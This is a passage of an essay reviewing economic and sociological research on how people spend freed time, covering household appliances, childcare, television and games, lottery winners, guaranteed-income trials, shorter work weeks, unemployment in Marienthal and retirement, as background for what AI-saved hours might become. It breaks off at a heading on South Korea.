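Much of the disagreement about hours comes from what each side counts. Lebergott counts cooking, laundry and cleaning but not shopping, driving and childcare, where Cowan found much of the new work. His figure of 18 hours also looks low compared with a survey that Greenwood and colleagues mention in a footnote, in which wives with jobs did 20.2 hours of housework a week in 1976 and wives without jobs did 34.

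Vanek's result has the opposite weakness, because it compares only women without jobs in two periods, and many more women had jobs by the second. Suppose that in both periods women without jobs do 55 hours of housework a week and women with jobs do 35. If the share with jobs rises from 5 to 50 percent, average housework falls from 54 hours to 45. A study of only women without jobs would miss that fall.

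The most complete estimates are in Ramey's *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009), which links old diary studies, the earliest from 1912, to modern surveys. Ramey and Francis used these figures for the century as a whole. Time spent on home production fell by about 19 hours a week among women aged 25 to 54, which is a large drop but less than half of Lebergott's 40. The *Engines of Liberation* model assumes that women do all the housework, so it leaves out the hours that men took on.

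The timing also counts against appliances as the main cause. Ramey and Francis report that women's housework fell mainly after 1965. But 52 percent of American households already owned a washing machine or could use one in their building by 1941, and 70 percent had a vacuum cleaner by 1960. If these machines had directly caused the fall, most of it should have come earlier. Instead, it came as married women were taking jobs in large numbers, which suggests that many did less housework because they had less time for it. Dryers, dishwashers and microwaves spread later, so appliances may still have contributed.

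Comparing households directly can't easily show whether appliances led wives to take jobs, because a wife with a job can more easily afford a dryer. *The Effect of Household Appliances on Female Labor Force Participation*, a study of the 1960 and 1970 American censuses, therefore predicts whether a wife owned an appliance from how common it was among single women in her state. Single women's employment did not rise over the decade, so it is unlikely to explain why they owned more appliances. The study attributes a substantial part of the rise in married women's employment in the 1960s to appliances.

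Evidence from other countries points the same way. Cavalcanti and Tavares (2008), in *Assessing the "Engines of Liberation"*, found that more women did paid work in countries where appliances were relatively cheaper. Medina, Sotelo and Velasquez (2025), in *Trade in Appliances, Household Production, and Labor Force Participation*, found that women's employment in Peru rose as imported appliances became cheaper. This is weaker evidence because it comes from two trends that coincided in one country.

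Appliances therefore probably made it easier for women to take jobs, but they did not reliably shorten the working week of women who stayed at home. A washing machine could lead one family to wash more and another to earn a second wage, depending on whether a decent job was available. Neither side of the dispute found that the saved hours mostly became leisure.

### More hours with children

Parents came to spend more time on childcare even though no machine required it. Ramey and Ramey (2010), in *The Rug Rat Race*, combined 13 American time-use surveys from 1965 to 2008. Their estimates imply that mothers aged 25 to 34 spent about 12 hours a week on childcare in 1975, with or without a college degree. By 2008, those without a degree spent about 16 hours and those with one nearly 21. Fathers of the same age increased their time from about 4 hours to between 8 and 10. Families became smaller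 over this period, and much of the added time went to older children, especially to organising their activities and driving them there.

The rise is hard to explain by wages. College-educated women's pay was growing quickly, so an hour at home meant giving up more pay, and the substitution effect should have pushed them towards paid work. Ramey and Ramey tested several other explanations, including fear of crime, higher incomes and greater enjoyment of childcare, and rejected them all.

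Garey and Valerie Ramey's "The Rug Rat Race" proposes that educated American parents spent more time on childcare because they were competing for places at good colleges. The number of college applicants began rising sharply in the mid-1990s, at about the same time as childcare hours. In Canada, where universities differ much less in prestige, educated parents' childcare time barely changed. Within the United States, parents spent more time on childcare in states with more competitive college admission. These are only correlations, and Canada differs from the United States in other ways, but a general change in how educated people like to raise children would not easily explain the difference between the two countries.

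A competition like this can absorb almost any amount of time. The number of college places stays the same even if every family adds an hour of coaching, and a family that stops risks falling behind. According to *Women caught up in 'rug rat race'* (2010), a news article about the study, college-educated mothers gave up nine hours of leisure a week for this. That is strong evidence against passivity, since these women had free time and chose to spend it on demanding work, though it is less clear that this was a good use of anyone's time.

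### When demand stops creating work

People have repeatedly responded to time-saving machines by wanting more of what the machines help to make, or by moving to other work. American workers in jobs more exposed to AI seem to have lengthened their working days too. But rising demand takes up people's time only if each extra unit still needs some of it. Washing machines, vacuum cleaners and cars met this condition because someone still had to load, push or drive them.

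Piped water is the counterexample. Before pipes, a family that wanted more water had to carry more. With running water, the family could use several times as much without carrying any, so higher demand no longer meant more carrying. Families had other things to do with the saved hours because pipes replaced only one chore. An AI system that could do most tasks from start to finish would leave far fewer tasks to fill the hours it saved.

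The two effects cancel only if people's income rises because their wages rise. Suppose the person who earned $10 an hour keeps that wage but also receives $1,000 a week from the state or from shares. Their potential income is $2,000, the same as when the wage doubled, but an hour off costs $10 instead of $20. Spending 40 percent of that income on free time therefore buys 80 hours instead of 40. If AI makes people richer without raising their wages, nothing offsets the income effect, and the stable leisure of the twentieth century is a poor guide to how much free time they will take.

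## How screens took the free time

Most of the leisure that Americans gained after 1965 went to television. The sociologist John Robinson and Geoffrey Godbey, a professor of leisure studies, made the best-known case for this in *Time for Life* (1999), which used time diaries to show that Americans had over an hour more free time a day than in the 1960s. Robinson said in the Los Angeles Times (1996) that free time had risen from 34 to 40 hours a week, and that people spent "an extra hour watching the tube" for every hour they gained. Television took 15 of the 40 hours and socialising took 6.7 (Salon, *What time bind?*, 1997).

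Other estimates are a little lower. Createquity's *Busyness as Usual* (2015), a review of the research, attributes more than six of eight extra weekly hours to television, and an interview in Kiplinger puts television's share at about two thirds.

Television viewing rose by 50 percent between 1965 and 1975 and then levelled off, according to a review of *Time for Life* in Times Higher Education. Robinson found the jump so hard to believe that he hired new coders to go through the diaries again, and they got almost exactly the same result.

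But extra free time can't explain all of that jump. If viewing rose 50 percent and levelled off at about 15 hours a week, it started at about 10, so television gained roughly five hours in a decade. Over the same decade, Aguiar and Hurst's narrowest measure of leisure, which includes television, rose by only two and a half hours. The samples differ somewhat, but on these figures about half of the new viewing replaced other pastimes. The replaced share would be larger if leisure grew as little as Ramey estimates.

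Television also took more time from men with less education. In 1985, men with no schooling beyond high school watched 17 hours a week and men with more education watched 13, although both groups had similar amounts of leisure. Aguiar and Hurst found that the better-educated men spent more time reading and sleeping. They suggest that people watched more as the number of programmes grew because good entertainment became easier to get. They admit this doesn't explain why educated men, who could watch the same programmes, responded less.

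### Screens in 2025

Americans still spent half their leisure time watching television in 2025, or 2.6 hours a day. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that they also spent 37 minutes a day playing games or using a computer for leisure, up from 25 minutes in 2015. Those aged 15 to 19 spent an hour and a half. Time spent socialising fell from 41 minutes a day to 35, and the share of people who socialised on a given day fell from 38 to 30 percent.

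The averages don't show whether the people who spent more time on screens were the same people who spent less time with friends. The computer category also includes social media, so some of the lost socialising may have moved online. It includes board games too, and one group of economists who use these data concede that they could be observing "a Scrabble boom, as opposed to a video game boom". Actual screen time is probably higher than any of these figures, since the diaries miss most background viewing and phone use.

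### How people divide extra free time

In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2021) considered two possible reasons why computers had taken so much of young men's time. Young men might have had more free time and spent it on the pastime that most readily takes up extra time, or computers and games might have become more fun. To separate the two, the researchers adapted the Engel curve, which shows how household spending on something changes as income rises. Spending on food rises more slowly than income, so food is a necessity, while spending on luxuries rises faster. A leisure Engel curve shows how the time spent on an activity changes as total free time rises.

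People tire of some pastimes faster than others. Aguiar and colleagues give each pastime a number, η (eta), that is high if its appeal fades slowly as people do more of it. They assume that people divide their time so that the last hour spent on each pastime is worth the same, since otherwise they could gain by switching. When someone gets more free time, the value of their last hour falls, and they add time to every pastime until each one matches the new, lower value. That takes a lot of extra time for a pastime whose appeal fades slowly and only a little for one whose appeal fades fast. The result is a simple rule:

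percentage rise in a pastime when total leisure rises by 1 percent = its η ÷ the average η

The average weights each pastime's η by the time people spend on it. Suppose someone has 60 hours of leisure and spends 6 on games, with an η of 2.5, and 54 on everything else, with an η of 0.83. The average is 1. If this person gains 6 hours of leisure, or 10 percent, time on games rises by 25 percent, or 1.5 hours, and time on everything else rises by 8.3 percent, or 4.5 hours. Games therefore account for a quarter of the added leisure, though they made up only a tenth of the original 60 hours.

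These responses are hard to measure because each diary covers a single day, and most people did not play a game that day. Aguiar and colleagues therefore sorted the diaries of 6,780 men aged 21 to 30 into 281 groups by education, industry, region and period. They left out full-time students under 25. They then compared groups whose free time differed, partly because the 2008 recession hit some industries and states harder than others.

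The table gives their figures for these young men. The last column is each response multiplied by the pastime's average share of leisure, and it shows how the men would divide one extra hour.

| Pastime | Hours a week, 2004–07 | Hours a week, 2014–17 | Response to 1 percent more leisure | Minutes of an extra hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and games | 3.3 | 6.1 | 2.48 percent | 11 |
| Television and films, including streaming | 17.4 | 15.8 | 1.19 percent | 19 |
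| Sleep, meals and washing beyond 7 hours a day | 24.3 | 26.0 | 0.76 percent | 18 |
| Socialising, including religious and civic activities | 7.8 | 7.6 | 0.46 percent | 3 |
| Other leisure, such as reading, exercise and hobbies | 8.3 | 8.0 | 0.97 percent | 8 |

By this estimate, young men would spend about half of an extra free hour on a screen and only three minutes with other people. This is the closest thing in the time records to a direct forecast of what they would do with hours freed by machines, but it is rough. When Aguiar and colleagues compared only men in the same industry, treating those without a job for a year as a separate group, the response of computer time to extra free time fell from 2.48 to 1.53, which would cut computers' share of the hour to about seven minutes. The response also comes from fairly small differences in free time, and it may not hold for someone who suddenly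 has 30 extra hours a week.

Not all of this time is passive. Some games demand skill and practice, and Aguiar and colleagues mention that players build skills that make the games more enjoyable. The computer row may include both an hour of chess and an hour of scrolling.

### Better games and fewer hours of work

Young men's computer time rose by 60 log points, or more than 80 percent, between 2004–07 and 2014–17. To estimate how much of this came from having more free time, Aguiar and colleagues compared it with time spent on sleep, meals and washing, which they assumed technology had barely changed. Time on these rose by 6.7 percent. Computer time responds about 3.3 times as strongly to extra leisure, so extra leisure alone should have raised it by about 22 log points. They attribute the other 38 to better technology.

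Young men gained 2.3 hours of leisure a week but added 2.7 hours at the computer, so the rest of their leisure shrank. If they had only been filling extra free time, their other pastimes should have grown too. The shift suggests that computer leisure itself had improved, and several changes could explain why. Consoles released in 2005 and 2006 let players join each other online, Facebook grew from 12 million users in 2006 to 360 million in 2009, and the price of games and computers fell by more than 13 percent a year relative to other goods.

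Television viewing fell over the same period, but evidence from Aguiar and colleagues suggests that games did not simply replace it. On days with major sports broadcasts, people watched about 11 more minutes of television, but their computer time did not fall. Young men who used computers more also spent slightly more of their remaining leisure watching television.

Better leisure makes an hour off more valuable, which affects the choice to work as a pay cut would. Aguiar and colleagues estimate that better computer leisure raised the value of young men's time by 2.5 percent. Standard estimates of how people respond to pay then imply that they would work 2.2 percent less, or about 50 minutes a week. In the diaries, their paid work fell by about 4.5 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for men aged 31 to 55, so computers could explain nearly half of the fall and nearly three quarters of the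 gap between the two groups. The estimated effect was under 1 percent for young women and zero for older men, whose computer time did not grow.

In this account, better entertainment drew people away from work, rather than filling hours that had already been freed. Passivity could therefore grow even if AI saved nobody any time, as long as it made leisure more attractive. But 50 minutes a week is a small effect from a decade of rapid improvement in entertainment, especially among the group most attracted to it.

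The figure is also uncertain, ranging from 1.5 to 5.2 percent depending on how quickly people are assumed to tire of leisure in general. The method counts any widespread change in taste as an improvement in technology. It also measures how much young men are willing to work at a given wage, which determines their actual hours only if employers would have hired them at that wage.

Young men may have worked less for other reasons. Employers may have needed fewer of them, and Aguiar and colleagues agree that this was the main cause during the recession. Young men's paid work fell by nearly four hours a week between 2007–08 and 2009–10, and they attribute only about a tenth of that to computers. Families may also have made it easier not to work. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that young men's budgets had come to depend less on their own earnings, especially because more of them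 lived with older relatives. They do not rule out any of these explanations, and more than one could be true.

Aguiar and colleagues leave out habit, which is the most important omission for the fear of enfeeblement. They assume that playing games this year does not change how much someone wants to play next year, because their survey interviews each person only once and so can't test this. If games are habit-forming, a recession could have lasting effects. Men who lost their jobs would play more and develop a taste or a skill for it, and some would be less keen to go back to work when jobs returned. That would be much closer to the loss of will that worries writers on AI than a one-time response to better games.

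### Products that people pay for with attention

Television channels and social media platforms give their services away and sell advertising, so they profit from an invention only to the extent that it captures people's time. A company that makes a better dishwasher has no such reason to take up its customers' time. Łukasz Rachel's *Leisure-Enhancing Technological Change* (2022) models an economy that has both kinds of company.

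In the model's simplest version, people value variety. They spread their free time over M free activities, such as channels or websites, and each hour of leisure becomes more valuable as M grows:

value of an hour of leisure = M^(1 ÷ (ν − 1))

Here ν (nu) is greater than 1 and measures how easily one activity can replace another. If ν is 3 and the number of activities quadruples, an hour of leisure becomes twice as valuable. Under the model's assumptions about preferences, people who live on their earnings then halve their working hours. Higher wages alone would not change working hours, but steady growth in free entertainment steadily reduces them.

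Rachel then explains why the entertainment keeps growing. Ordinary companies need people's attention to make their brands known, and platforms compete to supply it. Platforms appear only once the economy is rich enough for advertising to pay for them. Productivity then grows more slowly because people spend less time working and inventing things, platforms hire researchers who would otherwise have improved other products, and some profits move from ordinary companies to platforms. When Rachel calibrated the model to real economies, these effects accounted for between a third and a half of the recent slowdown in productivity growth. In the model, people end up worse off because the loss of other goods outweighs the pleasure of the free entertainment.

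In the model, attention-funded products could reduce work, but several facts fit it poorly. Television spread through American homes in the 1950s, yet average leisure was lower in 1960 than in 1940. Leisure also stopped growing after 1985, when the number of channels and then websites grew enormously. Aguiar and colleagues partly defend the model by arguing that better leisure need not reduce employment while wages and the demand for workers are also rising. They think it matters more when wages stagnate, as in the 2000s, because a job is then barely worth taking for more people.

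Like Aguiar and colleagues, Rachel leaves out habit and assumes that people who spend more time on something value it more. Robinson's surveys cast doubt on that assumption. According to the Maryland Population Research Center, people rated television among the activities they enjoyed least, along with work and chores, and rated volunteering, socialising and playing with children among the highest. Rachel notes that adding habit and addiction would make the model's losses larger.

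A less worrying explanation is that people may watch television because it fits the gaps in their day. Salon reports that most free time comes in short stretches between other activities, and it is hard to volunteer or visit a friend in a spare 20 minutes. Robinson and Godbey called television "ideally suited to taking up small gains in free time". If so, a machine that saves a few minutes at a time would mostly produce more viewing, but one that freed a whole day each week might not.

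### Does passive leisure weaken people?

An increase in television viewing harms people's abilities only if its effects last after the set is turned off. Comparing heavy and light viewers can't show whether they do, because the two groups already differ in health, schooling and income. Better evidence comes from places that got television at different times for reasons unrelated to the people who lived there.

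The psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams edited *The Impact of Television* (1986), the classic study of three towns in British Columbia. One had no television until the 1970s because its valley blocked the signal, one had a single channel and one had several. Researchers tested people in all three shortly before television reached the first town and again two years later. Before it arrived, that town's children did better than children in the other towns on a test of creative thinking that asked them to list unusual uses for everyday objects. Two years later, they did no better. Attendance at local clubs and events there, especially sports, also fell. This is what we would expect if screens made people passive by replacing activity and weakening an ability. But only one town gained television, and the researchers could not separate its effect from other changes there during those two years.

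The US government froze new television station licences from 1948 to 1952, so some cities got television years before others. The economist Matthew Gentzkow used this difference in *Television and Voter Turnout* (2006) and found that turnout fell once television arrived, by enough to explain a substantial part of its decline since the 1950s. People also bought fewer newspapers, listened to less radio and knew less about politics. The fall in turnout was largest in midterm congressional elections, which newspapers covered well and television largely ignored. Gentzkow attributes it to viewers switching from a source with a lot of political news to one with little. This left them with less reason to vote, or less idea whom to vote for, without necessarily making them lazier or less able.

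Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro applied the same method to children in *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (2008). They compared the 1960s test scores of teenagers who had grown up with television from infancy with those of teenagers who had not. The teenagers who had grown up with television scored very slightly higher on average, and the data were precise enough to rule out anything more than a small harm from each year of viewing. The gains were largest for children whose families did not mainly speak English at home or whose mothers had not finished high school. Television may have exposed these children to more language and information than their other activities would have.

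This is strong evidence against the idea that watching a screen is harmful in itself. However, the children watched the television of the 1950s and early 1960s, and their schools tested academic subjects, not creativity or persistence.

In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei studied the spread of Silvio Berlusconi's commercial network, Mediaset, across Italy in the early 1980s. The network broadcast almost nothing but entertainment at first, and it reached some towns several years before others. People in towns with early access were more likely to vote for Berlusconi's party when he first ran for office in 1994, and the difference lasted for five elections. It came mainly from the heaviest viewers, the very young and the elderly. People who had watched the network as children did worse on tests of basic skills as adults and were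 less involved in civic life.

The Italian and American results can be reconciled because the two studies compared different things. American children who got television early gained a new medium, and some of them would otherwise have had little exposure to English or general knowledge. Italians already had public television with news and educational programmes, and the new network gave them a way to avoid it. Gentzkow's turnout result also fits, since the harm came from television replacing newspapers and radio. Together the studies suggest that the content of leisure and what it replaces matter more than how passive it is. In the United States, television reduced voting while children's test scores held up, so a population can keep its abilities and still take less part in governing itself.

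## What people do when they need to work less or not at all

Most of the evidence on screens comes from people who gained a few hours of free time while working much as before. AI that could do most jobs would free far more time. The closest precedents are people who came into money, lost their jobs, moved to a shorter work week or retired. Their situations differ in whether their income continued, whether they chose to work less, and whether they still had a job.

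| Group | Income | Who decided on less work | Still had a job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | rose | the winners | most did |
| People given $1,000 a month | rose | the recipients | most did |
| Staff on a four-day week | unchanged | mainly the employer | yes |
| American workers in the 2008 recession | fell for those who lost work | employers | many did not |
| The Austrian village of Marienthal, 1930s | fell sharply | the factory's owners | few did |
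| Retirees | usually fell, but a pension continued | sometimes the retiree | no |

### When the money keeps coming

People with private incomes usually differ from others in many ways that affect how much they work. Lotteries avoid this problem because chance determines who wins how much. In *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption* (2001), Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote surveyed people who had played a Massachusetts lottery in the mid-1980s and, with their permission, obtained their Social Security earnings records. The 237 winners received an average of $55,200 a year for 20 years. On average, winners earned about 11 cents less for each dollar of prize money.

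The working-paper version, *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Supply, Earnings, Savings* (1999), found no clear change in working hours among people who won lottery prizes of about $15,000 a year, which was nearly as much as the average player earned. Winners of about $80,000 a year worked four to nine fewer hours a week than the $15,000 winners.

The 43 biggest winners received an average of $160,000 a year, about nine times what they had earned before. The share with any earnings fell from 70 percent in the year before they won to 33 percent six years after. Some would have stopped working anyway, since they were about 50 when they won, and the share also fell among players who won only small one-off prizes, from 69 to 57 percent. The evidence is weak because the group is very small and fewer than half of the winners answered the survey, but it suggests that a large guaranteed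 income leads many people, though not all, to give up paid work.

Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, used much better data. They matched about 200,000 Swedish lottery players to government records and compared people who had the same chance of winning each prize. Winning a million kronor (about $140,000, or six years of a typical Swede's disposable income) reduced the winner's working time by 1.3 hours a week and their chance of being in work by two percentage points. Winners' earnings fell almost at once and stayed lower for more than ten years, but winners were no more likely than other players to change employers or occupations.

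American lottery winners responded more strongly. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, used the tax records of about 90,000 people who had won at least $30,000. Winners' wages fell by around 10 percent in the first year. Households earned about 50 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income available to them that year. Low-income winners were the most likely to stop working, while high-income winners cut their earnings by more per dollar won.

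The gap between 11 cents and 50 cents is partly due to differences in measurement. Golosov and colleagues argue that earlier American studies understated the fall in earnings and overstated the size of the prizes, and they get similar results when they use those studies' measures. The Swedish response is still smaller on comparable measures, so the effect of money on work probably varies by country.

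These estimates are a rough check on the economists' model in which people spend a fixed share of their potential income on free time. If that share is 40 percent, a person who receives an extra unearned dollar works less and earns 40 cents less. The recent American figure is close to this, and the Swedish one is well below it. However, the average American prize was worth only about $8,000 a year for life, and none of these researchers recorded what winners did with their extra time.

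A cash experiment by OpenResearch, a non-profit research organisation, fills some of that gap. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, studied 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. A randomly chosen 1,000 received $1,000 a month for three years, and the rest received $50 a month. Average household income had been about $29,900 a year, so the larger payment raised it by around 40 percent. Participants also filled in time diaries on a phone app for one weekday and one weekend day each month.

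According to the paper's 2025 revision, people who received the larger payments worked one to two hours less a week than the others, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Most of the reduction came from people not having a job rather than working shorter weeks, possibly because low-paid jobs are often inflexible. At the start of the trial, 44 percent of those in work said they wanted more or fewer hours than they had.

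Recipients spent the largest share of the freed time on leisure, and some of it on travel and managing their finances. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small changes in time spent on childcare, exercise, job search or self-improvement. Recipients became more interested in starting a business, but the share who started one barely rose. Younger recipients may have studied more, though the difference could be due to chance.

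These results support a mild version of the passivity claim. People given money took some extra leisure and did not use it for anything especially demanding, but they kept doing the demanding things they already did. Their sense of well-being improved in the first year and then returned to the level of the comparison group. In a companion paper, the researchers found that recipients came to value work more.

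The payments also had a known end date, which gave people a good reason to keep a job. The American Enterprise Institute's *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) reviewed 30 randomised American trials and found that cash payments raised employment by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Vivalt and colleagues found a fall of 3.9 points, but their programme paid each person much more in total than the other recent trials they discuss. A permanent income large enough to replace a wage could have a much bigger effect, but no experiment has tested one.

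### Shorter weeks at the same pay

In four-day-week trials, people keep both their pay and their job. *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers' Well-Being* (Fan, Schor and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six English-speaking countries, taken before and after a six-month trial. Employers reorganised work to make it more efficient before shortening the week. According to a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, employees worked about five hours less a week on average, and those who cut their hours most reported the largest improvements in mental health and job satisfaction.

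Stress fell, although Fan told Scientific American that the team had wondered whether rushing to fit five days' work into four would raise it. Employees at 12 comparison companies did not report similar improvements in well-being. However, the organisations that tried the shorter week had volunteered, most were fairly small, and employees assessed their own health and performance. More than 90 percent of these organisations kept the shorter week, according to Common Dreams, a news site.

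There is less evidence about what people did with the extra day off. In interviews for the 2023 report on a large British trial, employees most often said they used it for "life admin", such as shopping and chores, which left more of the weekend free. Fathers in that trial increased their childcare time by 27 percent and mothers by 13 percent. These employees had a backlog of things to do, and the novelty of the extra day may not have worn off in six months.

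Evidence on longer-lasting reductions in work comes from Japan and South Korea, whose governments shortened the standard working week by law, Japan around 1990 and South Korea in the early 2000s. *Aggregate Impacts of a Gift of Time* (2012), by Jungmin Lee, Daiji Kawaguchi and Daniel Hamermesh, compared time diaries from before and after these laws. People spent most of the freed hours on leisure and personal care, and on average did no more housework than before. When American households got appliances, by contrast, the time saved on one chore often went into another. The Japanese and Korean workers had no new machines to change how they did housework, and a shorter week gave them no particular reason to do more of it.

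### When the work disappears

In the recession that began in late 2007, millions of Americans involuntarily lost hours of work. In *Time Use during the Great Recession* (2013), Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis used the American Time Use Survey to find out how people spent those hours. Because leisure had already been rising before the recession and housework had been falling, a simple before-and-after comparison would have suggested that about 80 percent of the lost hours went to leisure and almost none to housework.

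*How did time use change in the recession* (2012), a post on the Conversable Economist blog, describes how researchers compared states where unemployment rose a lot with states where it rose less. They concluded that about half of the lost working time went to leisure, mostly sleep and television, about 30 percent to home production, and between 2 and 6 percent to job search.

*The bulk of foregone market work time during the recent recession* (2011), a post on Josh Blackman's blog, lists more detailed shares from an earlier version of the paper. The table shows them as minutes of each lost hour of work.

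| Use of the lost hour | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Sleep | 12 |
| Other leisure, such as music, computers, exercise and hobbies | 9 |
| Cooking, cleaning and laundry | 8 |
| Television | 7 |
| Own health care, education and civic activities | 7 |
| Shopping | 5 |
| Home repairs | 4 |
| Childcare | 4 |
| Care of other adults | 2 |
| Job search | under 1 |

About half of each lost hour of work went to chores, care, health, education or civic activities. People watched more television, but they also cooked, repaired their homes and looked after relatives. The figures are state averages that include people who lost a few hours of overtime as well as those who lost their jobs, so a smaller group could have done very little without affecting the averages much.

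### Marienthal

Researchers found such a group in Marienthal, a village near Vienna whose textile factory closed in 1929 and 1930. The psychologist Paul Lazarsfeld had wanted to study how workers used their leisure, but Otto Bauer, a leader of the Austrian Social Democrats, told him this was a foolish subject at a time of mass unemployment. Lazarsfeld, Marie Jahoda, Hans Zeisel and their colleagues instead spent the winter of 1931–32 in the village and published *Marienthal: The Sociography of an Unemployed Community* in German in 1933.

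About 1,500 people lived there, and in roughly three quarters of the families nobody had a regular job. They had far more free time than before but did less with it. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for them. People left clubs and political organisations, and many cancelled the main Social Democratic newspaper. The village park, once well kept, became overgrown although almost everyone now had time to look after it.

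The researchers also asked people to write down what they had done during the day. Many men could account for only a few events, such as getting up, taking the children to school and eating lunch. Researchers watching the main street saw that men walked more slowly than women and stopped more often. Jahoda and her colleagues described the women as unpaid rather than unemployed, because they were still busy cooking, mending and looking after children, on less money than before.

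This is the strongest historical example of passivity, and it took hold in a village with an active political and cultural life. But the people of Marienthal were also poor, and the rules for unemployment relief punished initiative, which gave families good reason to do nothing. One man lost his relief because he had helped fell trees in return for firewood, and another because he had played the harmonica for tips.

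The researchers visited families and sorted them by attitude, from "unbroken" to "apathetic", then compared their incomes. Unbroken families had an average of 34 schillings a month per adult (counting each child as a fraction of an adult), and apathetic ones had 19. The researchers expected more families to become apathetic as their relief ran out and their clothes and furniture wore out. The comparison doesn't prove that poverty caused apathy, because more energetic people may have been better at finding money. Still, lost income could explain much of what happened in Marienthal, even if free time doesn't generally make people passive.

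### Retirement

Retirement is the most common way people stop working, and a pension usually continues for life. Retirement accounts for most of the leisure older Americans gained over the twentieth century, and they watch more television than younger adults. However, some of the freed time goes to housework. In *Consumption versus Expenditure* (2005), Aguiar and Hurst found that American retirees spent 17 percent less on food than people still in work, took 53 percent more time to prepare it, and ate just as well. In *Retirement and Home Production* (2012), Stancanelli and van Soest found that French men and women also did considerably more housework once they retired.

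Whether stopping work harms people's minds is more controversial. In *Mental Retirement* (2010), Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared people in their early sixties in the United States, England and 11 other European countries. Interviewers read each person ten words and asked them to repeat as many as they could, immediately and again a few minutes later. People remembered fewer words in countries where more of their age group had retired.

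Rohwedder and Willis estimated that retirement had a large negative effect on memory. Because poor memory could itself make people retire, they used differences between countries in the age at which governments start paying pensions, which doesn't depend on any one person's memory. If people in countries with earlier pensions remember less, and nothing else about those countries explains it, retirement is probably responsible.

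Retirement may weaken people's mental skills partly because work is often more stimulating than life at home. People who expect to retire soon may also have less reason to keep learning, so their skills may start to fade while they are still at work. AI could have a similar effect, since people who expect a machine to replace them may stop training before it arrives.

In *Mental Retirement and Schooling* (2013), Paul Bingley and Alessandro Martinello showed that countries with different pension ages also differ in how long their older citizens went to school. Schooling affects memory in old age, so ignoring it makes retirement look more harmful than it is. They concluded that this bias explains a large part of Rohwedder and Willis's result.

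Researchers using other designs have reached mixed conclusions. Eric Bonsang, Stéphane Adam and Sergio Perelman followed the same older Americans over several years in *Does Retirement Affect Cognitive Functioning?* (2012) and still found a decline after retirement. In *The Effect of Retirement on Cognitive Functioning* (2012), Norma Coe and colleagues used early-retirement offers from some American employers and found no clear harm to white-collar men and possibly a benefit to blue-collar men. Fabrizio Mazzonna and Franco Peracchi, in *Unhealthy Retirement?* (2017), found that retirement sped up cognitive decline for most European workers but brought an immediate improvement for those in physically demanding jobs.

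In *Effect of Retirement on Cognitive Function* (2018), Baowen Xue and colleagues used a long-running study that tested several mental abilities in British civil servants before and after they retired. Verbal memory declined 38 percent faster after retirement than before, even allowing for age. Reasoning and verbal fluency did not decline any faster. While they were working, civil servants in senior jobs lost verbal memory more slowly than others, but this difference disappeared when they retired.

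Retirement probably speeds up memory loss for some people, particularly those who leave mentally demanding jobs, but the early estimates were too high. The loss seems to affect only some abilities. This is evidence for skill loss more than for passivity, because a retiree can be busy all day and still get less practice at what their job required.

### Money, choice or a place in society

Marienthal's unemployed had lost their jobs and income involuntarily. The lottery winners had more money than before, could work as much as they liked, and mostly kept their jobs. Comparing the two groups can't show which of these differences mattered most, but some other studies separate their effects.

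Losing some work without choosing to does not appear to do people much harm when they still have a job and an income. Individual employees on a four-day week usually had limited say in the decision, and Japanese and Korean workers had their hours shortened by law, but neither group withdrew from ordinary life.

Cash doesn't fully replace a job, even for poor people, to whom money matters a great deal. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues ran an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh. They gave some a weekly cash payment and others a job that paid the same amount. The job improved psychological well-being substantially more than the cash did, and two thirds of those who had worked were willing to continue for no pay. Refugees in a camp have few other things to do, so the benefit of a job may be smaller elsewhere.

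In another German study, *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that unemployed people became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired. They had no job before or after, so their days probably changed little. Hetschko and colleagues suggest that the new retirees felt better because their social status had changed, since society expects unemployed people to work but not pensioners. If they are right, some of the misery of unemployment comes from not meeting an expectation that other people still meet.

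In 2020, the regional employment service began guaranteeing a job to everyone in the Marienthal area who had been unemployed for a long time. *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal* (Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner, 2022) found that participants were better off financially and felt more included. People still waiting for their guaranteed job also reported higher status and well-being. The security of a promised income could explain part of this, but the rise in status suggests that people also valued being needed.

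These studies mostly measure how people feel. They do not show that unemployed people lose the ability to run their own lives, or that a job would restore it. Together with Marienthal, they suggest that people are more likely to withdraw when they lose both their income and a recognised role than when they simply have more time.

In all these cases, most adults in the wider society still worked. Marienthal came closest to a community without jobs, and even its people depended on relief paid for by workers elsewhere. Working neighbours can make unemployment more shameful, and they make free time lonelier. In *Time as a Network Good* (2014), Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim found that unemployed Americans, like those with jobs, felt better at weekends, partly because their friends and families were free. If most people stopped working, not having a job would be less shameful and people would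 have more company on weekdays. But fewer people's work would sustain the habits and institutions that the lottery winners and pensioners could still rely on.

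## Where the hours saved by generative AI have gone

Lottery winners and pensioners gained free time by working less. Generative AI, which produces text, computer code and images on request, instead frees time by speeding up some of the tasks in a job, much as the washing machine shortened laundry without ending housework.

Most workers have saved little time so far. For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. Of those with jobs, 55 percent did not use AI regularly, and a third used it at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. Nine percent of workers said it saved them eight hours or more a week, and they accounted for over half of all the hours saved, so very few workers saved close to the average amount.

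### Slack at work in South Korea

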